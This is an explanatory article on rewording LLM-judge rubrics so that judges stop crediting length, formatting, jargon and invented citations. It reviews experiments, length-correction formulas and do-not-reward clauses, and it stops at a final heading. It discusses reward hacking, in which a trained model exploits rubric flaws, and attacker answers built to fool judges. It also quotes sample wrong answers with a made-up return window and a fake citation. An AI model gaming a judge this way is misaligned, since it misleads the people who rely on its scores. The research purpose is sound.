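# Rewording LLM-judge rubrics so that they stop rewarding length, formatting and jargon

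## How a language model grades with a rubric, and where surface markers enter

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually from other language models, according to written instructions. The instructions usually include a rubric, which is a list of the standards a good answer meets. Each separately scored standard is a criterion. Rubrics come from schools and universities, and AI developers adopted them for tasks that have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether advice is sound or a summary is fair, and human graders are slow and expensive when there are thousands of answers to mark.

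Language-model judges often give high marks to answers that look good but are wrong or empty. Some remedies change only the rubric, for instance by adding a sentence saying that an answer earns nothing for its length. It is hard to know whether the new wording still works on answers, prompts and judges that weren't used to develop it.

### What goes in and what comes out

The judge receives one block of text containing the prompt (the question or task), the answer to grade, the rubric and sometimes a reference answer. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) contains a complete example. The opening line describes the model as a fair judge. The task description, the instruction, the response and a rubric for a single attribute follow in that order. The model must write feedback that keeps strictly to the rubric, then an integer from 0 to 4, and nothing else.

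Many judge prompts are much less detailed. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge rate a response from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", and those three nouns are the entire rubric. Longer rubrics split the grading into parts. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish holistic rubrics, which give one overall mark, from analytic rubrics, which give a mark for each dimension, and atomic rubrics, which break the standard into yes-or-no statements.

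Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe software that sends every criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that a good impression on one point is less likely to colour the mark on another. Each call returns a verdict (met, unmet or cannot assess) and a sentence or two of explanation. The software then combines the verdicts, normally as a weighted sum. If $v_i$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_i$ is that criterion's positive weight, then

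$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Under additive aggregation, an answer that fails one of three equally weighted criteria scores two thirds, whatever that criterion was about. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights, which subtract points when the judge finds a fault named in the rubric.

A judge can give a single answer an absolute mark (pointwise scoring) or pick the better of two answers to the same prompt (pairwise comparison). Developers rely on comparison when they collect preferences, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while reward modelling, rubric-based grading and feedback to students need an absolute mark. The two formats can disagree. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of a judge that scores answer A at 5 and answer B at 4 but does not consistently prefer A when it compares them. In one hybrid, from *Open Rubric System* (2026),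 the judge compares two answers criterion by criterion, and a step outside the judge adds up the results.

The grading format matters a lot when testing a reworded rubric. A judge can correctly pick the better of two bad answers, so a rubric that helps it compare answers may still let it give a false answer nine out of ten.

### One judge, two rubrics

Take a judge $J$ whose weights stay fixed. Give it a prompt $p$, an answer $x$ and a rubric $r$, and it returns a score. Hold the rubric constant as well, and what remains is a function from prompts and answers to scores:

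$$M(p,x) = J(p,x;r).$$

The notation follows *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing and repairing rubrics. Changing the rubric $r$ leaves the judge model $J$ the same but makes the measuring instrument $M$ a different one, which may rank the same answers differently. A figure for "the accuracy of the judge" therefore means little unless we know which rubric the judge used.

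Roy and colleagues illustrate the point with a shop's returns policy, an example expanded here. Suppose the prompt includes the policy, which allows 30 days for returning electronics. A customer asks whether they can return headphones they bought 35 days ago. One answer opens warmly, gives an invented 60-day return window under a bold heading, lists four steps for sending the headphones back and wishes the customer a good day. Another answer says in two sentences that the limit for electronics is 30 days and that the shop therefore cannot take the headphones back.

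Now suppose the rubric requires a response to be "helpful, factual and clear". A judge may well give the 60-day answer a high mark, because it offers the customer a way forward in plain steps. Only the "factual" criterion counts against it, and that criterion doesn't require the judge to compare the number in the answer with the one in the policy. Even a judge that detects the mismatch has to combine three qualities into one mark, and the answer looks excellent on two of them.

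A narrower rubric could read: "Compare every deadline, price and condition in the answer with the policy text. The answer passes only if all of them match." With this rubric, the same model has a specific comparison to make, 60 against 30, and is much more likely to fail the same answer.

Rewording a criterion cannot supply information that is missing from the judge's input. Without the policy text, the judge has no 30 to compare with the 60. Roy and colleagues therefore list, as one feature of a well-formed criterion, that a judge can assess it from the prompt, the response and any supplied context.

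### Accepts, rejects and surface markers

A score turns into a decision once somebody sets a cut-off and treats everything above it as good. Whether an answer really is good depends on a standard outside the judge, such as a panel of people or the returns policy itself. That leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Judge scores it high | Judge scores it low |
|---|---|---|
| **Good answer** | True accept: the two-sentence refusal passes | False reject: the refusal fails, perhaps for being curt |
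| **Bad answer** | False accept: the 60-day answer passes | True reject: the 60-day answer fails |

Overall agreement with the outside standard can hide a high rate of false accepts. If a judge accepts 76 of 80 good answers and 10 of 20 bad ones, it is right 86 times out of 100 but accepts half of the bad answers. A judge that rejects everything has no false accepts, so both the false-accept rate and the false-reject rate have to be reported.

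False accepts and false rejects need not be equally serious. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a judge decides whether a software agent has completed its task, a false accept puts a broken agent into service, while a false reject only leads to a retry. That seems right for a release check. It is less convincing when a model learns from the scores, because a judge that keeps failing short, correct refusals will train the model to stop giving them.

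Surface markers very often cause false accepts like the 60-day one. A surface marker is a visible feature of an answer, such as length, headings, citations or technical terms, that can be present without the quality it suggests. The bold heading and the four numbered steps are surface markers of a well-organised, competent reply. A reference to "section 4.2 of our returns policy" would also work as a marker, whether or not a section 4.2 exists. Quinn and colleagues describe the same thing in agents. An agent verifies the customer's identity, narrates its plan and signs off with a polished confirmation, but the booking has failed with an error.

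Any of these features can belong in a good answer. Headings help in a long answer, and so do citations that support their claims. A judge goes wrong when it credits the marker instead of the quality it is supposed to indicate. The rubric has to be reworded carefully, because one that penalized every heading would only replace false accepts with false rejects.

### Rubrics for one prompt and rubrics for thousands

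The narrower returns rubric above does not contain the number 30, and it would work equally well for a question about shipping costs or a warranty. This makes it a policy-level rubric, one that its users apply across many prompts. ("Policy" here means a standing rule, not the shop's policy.) Roy and colleagues' standard examples are the specifications and constitutions in which AI companies set out how their models should behave.

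A prompt-specific rubric is written for a single prompt, so it could state that the answer must give 30 days as the limit. Writing one by hand for every prompt takes a lot of work, so developers often have a language model do it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) instructs that model to write criteria that have a clear pass or fail and are tied to what the user asked. It forbids vague words such as "good" and "high-quality", as well as criteria that answer the question directly.

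Wording matters more in a policy-level rubric because its author cannot write down the right answer. The author has to describe a kind of failure in general terms, clearly enough that a judge will recognise it in subjects the author never considered. A badly phrased sentence also affects every prompt the rubric covers.

### What happens to the scores

People put the scores to three main uses, and a false accept does different damage in each.

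The most familiar use of rubric grading is benchmarking, where scores rank competing systems. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research everyday and work questions, a judge marks each criterion pass or fail. A task's score is the weighted sum of these marks, and a system's score is the unweighted average across tasks. False accepts, where the judge passes a criterion the answer doesn't meet, inflate the system's score. A system that writes long, heavily formatted answers is likely to gain more from these errors than a terse one, which can change the ranking.

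Developers also filter training data this way. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a small judge model to grade synthetic question-and-answer pairs on a five-point rubric, and only pairs that score 4 or 5 enter the training set. If the judge scores a bad pair too high, the next model trains on it.

Training is the most demanding use. The model under training produces several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a research model, gives every question its own weighted criteria, and the score on those criteria counts towards the reward. If the headphones question were used in this kind of training with the "helpful, factual and clear" rubric, and the 60-day answer outscored the honest refusal, the update would make the model more likely to invent generous return windows in the next batch.

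In a benchmark or a filter, the answers exist before the judge scores them, so the number of false accepts depends on which answers are in the set. During training, the answers themselves shift towards whatever the rubric over-rewards. The result is reward hacking, in which the measured score rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. According to *RubricCraft* (2026), once a rubric becomes a reward, its defects become the target of the model trained on it. Quinn and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

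### Why anyone would edit the words

A judge's developers can correct it by fine-tuning it on graded examples or replacing it with a larger model, but rewriting the rubric is usually cheaper. The edit takes effect at the next call, needs no training run, and works even with a commercial model whose weights the user cannot change. A pharmacist or a shop manager can also read a criterion, object to it and propose a better one, which they could hardly do with the model's weights.

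Even when a rubric is readable, we can't see how the judge reaches its mark. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the explanations a judge attaches to its verdicts are rationalisations after the fact. A judge can cite the new clause in its explanation and still grade as it did before. Finding out whether an edit worked requires a test on answers of known quality.

Because adding a sentence to a rubric takes only a minute, an author risks adding one for every bad answer that turns up, until the rubric describes those answers very well but covers little else.

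### Three meanings of "held-out"

The guard against this is held-out data, meaning prompts, answers or labels that nobody used to write the repair or, as people often forget, to select it. Quinn and colleagues revise a rubric against one set of cases, choose among the candidate versions on another, and measure the chosen version on a third set whose tasks appear in neither. The score from the second set would have overstated the chosen version's performance, because they chose that version for its score on that set.

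Researchers use "works on held-out data" to mean at least three different things, and a repaired rubric can work in one sense but fail in another.

The wording may have worked on new answers to the same prompts. Suppose whoever wrote the returns criterion had seen only the headphones question and the 60-day answer. This test would add other answers to the headphones question, perhaps one that invents a restocking fee. If the criterion works on those too, its wording covers more than the one sentence that led to it, but this is little evidence that it will work on questions about other subjects.

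New prompts test a rubric's wording more strictly. *Rubricon* (2026) gives an example from a training study. It divides 1,704 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with criteria written by physicians, into 1,204 for training and 500 for evaluation. Automatically generated rubrics supply the training rewards, and the physicians' criteria are used for the final grading. Both the prompts and the rubrics are therefore new in the evaluation, but the same model applies the criteria throughout, so a blind spot in that model could go unnoticed. If rubrics are prompt-specific, each new prompt also needs a new rubric, so the test evaluates the method of writing rubrics more than any particular wording.

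The remaining sense concerns new judges or attackers. Wording that corrects one model's habits may do nothing for a model with different habits, and the only way to find out is to give the same rubric to another judge. An attacker is a person or model that has the text of the rubric and writes answers to score high while violating its intent. Ordinary answers, even new ones, test a rubric much less severely because nobody wrote them to exploit it. A model trained on a judge's scores ends up close to an attacker, without anyone intending it, because each update moves it toward higher scores. Careful training studies therefore use two judges. The model learns from the scores of the training judge, and a reference judge, which is a different and usually stronger model, checks the result. When the training judge's scores rise and the reference judge's do not, reward hacking is the first thing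 to suspect.

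## Controlled experiments: which surface features raise scores, why, and what a plain instruction to ignore them does

Long answers with headings often score well, and often deserve to, so researchers can't tell from high scores alone whether the judge rewarded the headings or the content. They separate the two by changing an answer's length, layout or tone while keeping its content fixed, so that any change in score comes from the surface feature.

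### Holding the content fixed

In the simplest design, the judge compares two versions of the same answer, such as one in plain paragraphs and one with headings and bullet points. The correct verdict is a tie, so any consistent preference is a bias. Researchers can also alter a single answer, for example by adding blank lines, and check whether the judge gives it the same score as before. A harder test adds the surface feature to a wrong answer, removes it from a right one, and counts how often the judge still picks the right one.

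The same judge can do badly on one of these tests and well on another. A judge that chooses the answer with headings whenever two answers are equally good may still reject a false answer with headings when comparing it with a true one. The tie test detects a preference, but only the wrong-answer test shows whether that preference is strong enough to make the judge accept wrong answers.

A simple equation explains why fixing the content works. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of three parts. In the notation used earlier, with prompt $p$, answer $x$ and rubric $r$, it reads

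$$J(p,x;r) = q(p,x) + B(x) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, which changes when the same judge grades the same answer again. Nobody can observe $q$ directly. But if $x$ and $x'$ have the same content, they have the same $q$, and it drops out when we subtract one score from the other:

$$J(p,x';r) - J(p,x;r) = B(x') - B(x) + (\varepsilon' - \varepsilon).$$

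Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise but not the bias. The subtraction fails if the rewriting also changed the quality, for instance because the longer version explains something the shorter one left out, so the results depend on how closely the pairs match in quality. The equation also assumes that bias depends only on the answer, but in practice it also varies with the subject of the question.

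### Markdown and length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) tested five judges on pairs of this kind: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. The experiments date from April to June 2025, so none of these models is current.

The controlled part has 375 pairs of answers. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers averaging 64 words and expansions averaging 178 words, which were supposed to elaborate without adding facts. Another 50 pairs compare a markdown version (headings, bullets, bold type) with the same content in plain prose, and 50 more repeat those pairs in reverse order. In 25 pairs, a full answer of about 485 words is paired with the same answer cut to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer one is better. The remaining 200 pairs test whether a judge favours the answer shown first or answers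 from its own model family.

Soumik's bias score is the share of verdicts for the version with the marker minus the share for the version without it. It runs from −1 to 1, and an unbiased judge scores 0. A judge that never calls a tie and scores 0.76 chooses the markdown version 88% of the time.

| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards the longer answer | Complete answer preferred to a truncated one |
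|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Formatting had the largest effect overall. Answer order, a major worry in earlier work, had little effect, and no judge's position bias exceeded 0.04. The preference for markdown depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in every maths and factual pair but showed no preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o clearly preferred prose (−0.45).

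The judges would be right to prefer markdown if it were easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer went through 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o was close at 53%, while the other four judges picked markdown in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Two readers are very few, and they agreed only 53% of the time. Still, the reader who liked markdown more picked it 63% of the time, far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%.

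The results for length are less uniform. Three judges preferred the padded answer, one was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short one. All five nearly always chose the complete answer over a truncated one, so even the judges that favoured longer answers weren't scoring on word count alone. The length pairs are flawed, however, because in 16 of the 50 the "expansion" came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the longer answer in them is the original, not the padded one.

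Models trained to output a score directly, known as reward models, show the same split. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports significant length effects in every reward model it examines. An older one favours long answers, while several newer ones penalise them. The paper also finds that correcting for length bias can go too far, so that a model prefers a concise wrong answer to a correct one. It is no longer safe to assume that a particular judge favours long answers, although that was a fair generalisation a few years ago.

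### Blank lines, spaces and indentation

Unlike markdown, extra blank lines don't organise an answer, so they shouldn't affect a judge's mark. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, presents software that automatically adds or removes blank lines, inserts clusters of spaces within lines or indents lines, without changing the words. The software also produces paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, and exact repeats. A judge's score on each test is the share of cases in which it gives the correct mark.

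The authors conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than wording changes do. Their clearest example is Persuade, a collection of school essays marked from 1 to 6. Averaged over four judges, the marks were as expected for 60% of paraphrased essays but for only 35%, 52.5% and 40% of essays with the three layout changes. The figures were 42.5% for longer versions and 47.5% for shorter ones.

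The exact repeats weaken that conclusion. When the judges saw an unchanged essay again, they gave the expected mark only 37.5% of the time, so most of the movement on Persuade could be $\varepsilon$ rather than $B$. On these repeats, they missed the expected mark by about 0.8 points on average. They missed by 1.3 points for one of the layout changes, but came closer than on the repeats for the other two.

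The evidence that layout affects marks is somewhat stronger on HarmBench, where judges decide yes or no whether an answer is harmful. Exact repeats scored 68% there, and the layout changes scored between 50% and 62%. But Dev and colleagues drew only ten original answers from each of these benchmarks, so gaps of that size amount to one or two answers per judge. They also measured whether marks changed, not whether they rose, so the study can't show that any layout earns extra credit. It does show that an experiment on surface markers needs a set of exact repeats for comparison.

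### What nine strategies achieved

Soumik also tested ways of making judges better. The study counts nine strategies, of which one is the baseline, a minimal prompt that asks for a verdict and reasons. The main results cover four others:

- **Order swap:** the judge sees the pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie.
- **Rubric:** the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then gives a verdict.
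- **Reasoning first:** the judge must write a step-by-step analysis before its verdict.
- **Combined:** the rubric and the step-by-step analysis in one prompt, run twice with the order swapped.

The other four are a majority vote over three runs of one judge, a panel of judges from different companies, a reference-guided prompt and a larger combination. Soumik reports their results only in an appendix and the released data.

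The first measure of success was agreement with human verdicts on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions whose answers people have compared.

| Judge | Baseline | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
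| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

With 400 pairs, the study can reliably detect gains of about 4 to 5 points. Five gains are significant at the 5% level in a regression that accounts for all strategies being tested on the same pairs. Three came from the combined prompt, with Claude Sonnet 4 (+11.5 points, p < 0.0001), Gemini 2.5 Flash (+7.5, p < 0.0001) and Llama (+4.5, p = 0.011). The other two came from Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning first (+7.3, p = 0.0009) and Flash with the order swap (+4.7, p = 0.004). The rubric alone made no significant difference to any judge.

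Among 20 comparisons, a few will look significant by luck. The abstract reports three gains that remain significant after a standard correction for this (Holm-Bonferroni), but the discussion reports two. The counts probably differ because the study uses two tests. Claude's gain from reasoning first remains significant with the regression's p-value of 0.0009, but not with the p-value of 0.004 from McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that one strategy got right and the other got wrong. The two largest gains remain significant with either test.

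The cause of those gains is less clear. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but at baseline four of the five judges did so only 3% or 4% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers turns inconsistent verdicts into ties, and under the combined prompt Flash's ties rose to 16% and Llama's to 20%. Part of Flash's and Llama's improvement probably comes from these extra ties, which are unrelated to whether headings influence them less. Claude Sonnet 4's ties fell from 24% to 12%.

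The second benchmark, LLMBar, tests the problem of surface markers more directly. In each pair, one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. A tie is always wrong, and the order swap lowered agreement for all five judges, by between 1.5 and 11 points. The combined prompt cut Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%. Reasoning first worked best, although only Claude Sonnet 4's gain, from 74% to 87%, was significant. With the rubric alone, four judges stayed within two points of their baseline and Llama fell from 66.5% to 58.5%, a drop that is not significant after correction for multiple tests.

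On the controlled pairs, reasoning first reduced the bias towards markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the combined prompt, which did best on MT-Bench, the bias was 0.73 and 0.74. That prompt also introduced a bias towards length in two judges that had none: GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4 from −0.12 to +0.14. A judge can therefore agree with people more often and still be just as biased towards markdown, so a rise in overall agreement is poor evidence that a change to a rubric has corrected the bias towards surface features.

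None of the strategies in the main comparison tells the judge to ignore formatting or length. Soumik recommends stripping formatting before judging or telling the judge to disregard it, but the study doesn't test that instruction.

### A plain warning

Advice of this sort is common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length. That would increase the bias of a judge like Claude Sonnet 4, which already slightly favoured the shorter answer.

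In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a more careful warning, which names the bias without asking the judge to penalise it. They used the harsher design, in which the wrong answer carries the surface marker. For citations and jargon, they took questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and had a language model add invented research to the wrong answer. In one pair, the wrong answer says that phones die if charged past 100% and cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al.", while the correct answer says in plain words that nothing in particular happens. For formatting, the wrong solution to a maths problem has typeset equations and a heading for every step, and the right solution is in plain text. Two further sets cover longer wrong answers to maths problems and wrong answers in a very confident tone. Each marker has 500 pairs.

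The standard prompt already includes a general instruction to avoid bias and be objective, so the experiment compares that instruction with a specific warning. The length warning includes the sentence "A longer answer with more steps is NOT necessarily more correct" and an instruction not to mark an answer down for being short. The citation warning says that fake references and academic jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that a casual answer may still be right.

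The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer, first with the standard prompt and then with the warning.

| Marker on the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and jargon | 78.8% → 90.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |
| Confident tone | 99.0% → 99.0% | 92.4% → 96.0% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| Length | 94.0% → 95.2% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 76.4% → 75.4% |
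| Formatting | 97.6% → 96.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 91.2% → 90.8% |

The warning roughly halved the errors that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma made on invented citations. It had almost no effect on errors from length and formatting, and most of the small changes were increases. Claude Opus 4.6 made so few mistakes on formatted answers that it had little room to improve, but Gemma was wrong on nearly a quarter of the length pairs and the warning didn't help.

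The other method that Yin and colleagues tried did help. The judge reviews its first decision for signs of a named bias and then decides again. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6% on the length pairs and from 91.2% to 95.6% on the formatting pairs. The review helped Claude Opus 4.6 much less when the instruction didn't name the bias. Its accuracy on the length pairs rose from 94.0% to 98.6% when the instruction named length, but only to 94.8% when the judge was told to look for "any systematic bias".

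The ranking reversed for citations. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the 500 citation pairs wrong with the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of these and the second look corrected 28. One question asked what link between vaccination and autism a *Lancet* paper by Andrew Wakefield had confirmed. On its second look, the judge wrote that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but it kept its wrong verdict because the answer it had chosen addressed the question more directly. The warning seems to work by making the judge discount the citation before it reaches a verdict.

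These results are seriously limited because the answer with the marker is always the wrong one in the citation, tone and formatting sets. A judge that distrusted every citation, real or invented, would score 100% on the citation set. The experiment therefore shows fewer false accepts but can't measure how many false rejects the warning causes, for instance when a correct answer cites a real study. It also uses only factual and mathematical questions with one right answer, and the authors leave open whether the effect carries over to tasks such as creative writing. Finally, it tests a warning in the judge's general instructions, which is not the same as a do-not-reward clause inside a criterion.

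### Why judges credit the markers

The most familiar explanation is that judges learned to favour long answers from people. Developers train language models on human preferences between answers, so if people lean towards long answers, the models will too. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compares human and machine graders on multilingual data, finds that both slightly favour longer answers, people a little more than machines. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises work from 2023 in which reward models trained on preferences learned to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help.

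Inheritance from people can't fully explain these preferences, because judges often hold them more strongly than people do. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) finds that judges agree with people less often when people preferred the shorter answer. Soumik's two readers were almost indifferent to markdown, while most of the judges were not. Training seems to turn a mild human preference into a strong rule, though no experiment here traces that change inside a single model.

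A second explanation is that long, well-organised answers often are better, so length is a reasonable clue for a judge that can't check everything. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a 2024 analysis that attributes longer answers' wins mainly to the extra information they carry. Soumik's truncated pairs fit this explanation, and so does the finding that the preference for markdown is strongest in maths and factual questions, where headings and lists are most useful. Length misleads the judge when somebody adds words without adding information. It also fails as a clue in training, where Wang and colleagues found that models discover a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tends to accompany real success.

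Form is also easier to check than truth. A judge can easily spot a heading or a citation, but it may not have the knowledge to tell whether the cited study exists. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google guidance on a halo effect, in which clean formatting or polished writing raises scores on unrelated criteria. Google's remedy, much like Rao and Callison-Burch's, is to grade each criterion separately.

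The figures from Yin and colleagues partly support this explanation. Formatting rarely misled their judges about maths problems, which a judge can work through for itself, while invented citations often misled them. But Gemma was right on 92.8% of the confident-tone pairs and 51% of the citation pairs, and both kinds of pair come from the same set of questions. Gemma evidently had enough knowledge to judge most of those questions correctly. A citation therefore seems to override the judge's knowledge as well as fill gaps in it, because it looks like evidence. Attack studies such as *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* likewise report that text with no substance can get credit from strong judges.

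The last explanation is that the rubric itself rewards these features. A criterion may ask for form outright, as when it requires an answer to be well structured, and a judge that rewards headings is then applying the criterion as written. More often the effect is indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that on HealthBench, whose questions OpenAI published, a longer answer has more opportunities to meet criteria that add points. This can happen even if no criterion mentions length. OpenAI estimates that 500 extra characters add 3.92 points out of 100 on the hard version of HealthBench but only 0.20 on the Consensus version. If bias in the judge model were the only cause, extra length should raise scores by similar amounts on both.

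Automatic methods can also produce rubrics that reward form. Roy and colleagues have a language model list the ways in which preferred and rejected answers differ, merge similar items, and rank the resulting criteria partly by how many differences each one covers. They point out that length or brevity may distinguish many pairs even though the longer answer wins only about half the time. Such a criterion can enter the rubric because it is easy to apply, even though people never cared much about it. They added a step to remove such criteria.

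The right fix depends on the cause. If the rubric includes criteria that reward form, rewording can remove them. If the judge can't tell a real study from an invented one, an added instruction can make it more cautious but can't supply the missing knowledge. If the preference for form is in the model's weights, the wording has to counteract it every time the judge grades an answer.

### Correcting the score afterwards

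Some evaluators leave the rubric alone and adjust the scores. The best-known early method is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a reference model's. A regression estimates how much of the judge's preference is associated with the difference in length, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. AdapAlpaca, a variant from the same year, instead compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

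Whether a ranking needs this kind of correction depends on how much the competing systems differ in length. *AudioJudge* (2025), on judges of spoken answers, finds that when people had rated two answers equal, every judge it tests has a significant bias toward the longer one. This bias barely changes the ranking of systems, because such pairs make up only about 20% of the data and no system gains much more from them than another.

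HealthBench is a different case. OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the relation between length and score. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the formula as

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000),$$

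where $s$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the length in characters and $c$ is the slope. For HealthBench Professional, the set for clinicians, $c$ is $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$, or 1.47 points per 500 characters on a scale of 100.

This correction can reverse a ranking. In the KMed report's own runs on HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment and trails 57.8 to 59.1 after it. Judging from these scores, Claude's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT's about 3,100. At those lengths, the order changes once the penalty exceeds roughly 1.2 points per 500 characters. The actual penalty isn't far above that, and it is based only on OpenAI's models. If extra length adds a different amount of useful content to Claude's answers than to theirs, Claude's penalty should be different too.

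The formula treats all characters alike, whether they belong to a drug dose or a polite closing line. It also rewards brevity, so a system that returned blank answers and earned nothing from the rubric would receive 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, where OpenAI gives GPT-5.3 Instant an adjusted score of 20.2. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) partly guards against this by adjusting each answer separately and keeping any answer with a safety-critical error at zero, however short it is.

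Once developers know the length penalty, they can also tune answers to it. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose developers compared scores at different lengths on 525 samples. Answers under 2,000 characters scored lowest because they left out content covered by the rubric. Above 5,000 characters, the penalty outweighed the points gained from extra content. The developers then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler but never doses or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the score rose. Those instructions may well have improved the answers, but the adjusted score can't separate that improvement from the benefit of writing to a length that scores well.

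## Clauses that withhold credit: do-not-reward clauses and false-positive anchors

A length formula can't tell useful text from padding, but a judge that reads the answer can try to if the criterion requires it. Roy and colleagues work from a fixed list of seven edits that make a criterion harder to satisfy with an answer that lacks substance. Two of these, score caps and non-compensation rules, limit the mark when something essential is wrong. The other five change what earns credit, and of those, do-not-reward clauses and false-positive anchors target surface markers most directly.

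A do-not-reward clause names a feature that earns no credit by itself. For example, one repaired rubric keeps the criterion "Response is well-structured and organized" and adds "Do not reward: bullet lists or numbered headings that add no semantic content." An answer can still score high for structure, but only through the order and connection of its ideas.

A false-positive anchor describes a whole kind of answer that has wrongly scored high, and rules out a high score for it. The criterion "Demonstrates domain expertise" encourages name-dropping, so the repair adds a note that naming papers without discussing them, or listing technical terms without applying them, doesn't count as expertise.

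Writing a false-positive anchor requires having seen answers that the judge wrongly accepted, not just guessing that it may favor headings. For each criterion, Roy and colleagues assemble a packet of rightly and wrongly graded answers, borderline cases, and cases on which judges disagree. The wrongly accepted answers come partly from ordinary preference data and partly from a model instructed to exploit the criterion. A language model then proposes edits, which are limited to the seven types on the list because unrestricted edits could broaden the criterion unnoticed.

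The two patterns overlap, and the difference matters most for mixed answers. Suppose an answer has three paragraphs of sound analysis followed by a list of papers it never discusses. A do-not-reward clause excludes the list but lets the analysis count. With an anchor, a judge might fail the whole answer because it matches part of the description. The word "alone" reduces that risk, as in "A list of papers alone does not demonstrate expertise."

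### Zero credit or a penalty

A do-not-reward clause sets a feature's value to zero, while a penalty sets it below zero, which is often a mistake. In the weighted sum that Rao and Callison-Burch use, a negative weight lowers the total without changing the maximum. Suppose accuracy and relevance each have a weight of 10, and "uses headings" has a weight of −5. An accurate, relevant answer without headings scores 20/20, or 1. The same answer with useful headings scores 15/20, or 0.75. If a do-not-reward clause replaces the penalty, both versions should score 1.

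Penalties are fair for errors such as invented citations, but not for features such as headings. The software's default prompt tells the judge to mark a negative criterion as met only when the answer makes the error, not when it mentions the error to warn against it. A rubric also needs positive criteria. If it has only negative ones, every answer starts at 1 and loses points for faults, so a blank answer would get full marks.

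Someone also has to decide how large a penalty should be. If a judge overrates headings by one point, a one-point deduction cancels the bias in that judge but creates the opposite bias in a judge that had none. Withholding credit needs no such estimate, because the target is zero effect in every judge. But the usual wording, "Do not reward headings," does nothing about a judge that marks headings down. A more careful clause would read "Headings neither raise nor lower the score." The length warning that Yin and colleagues tested also covered both directions.

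### A feature and its empty use

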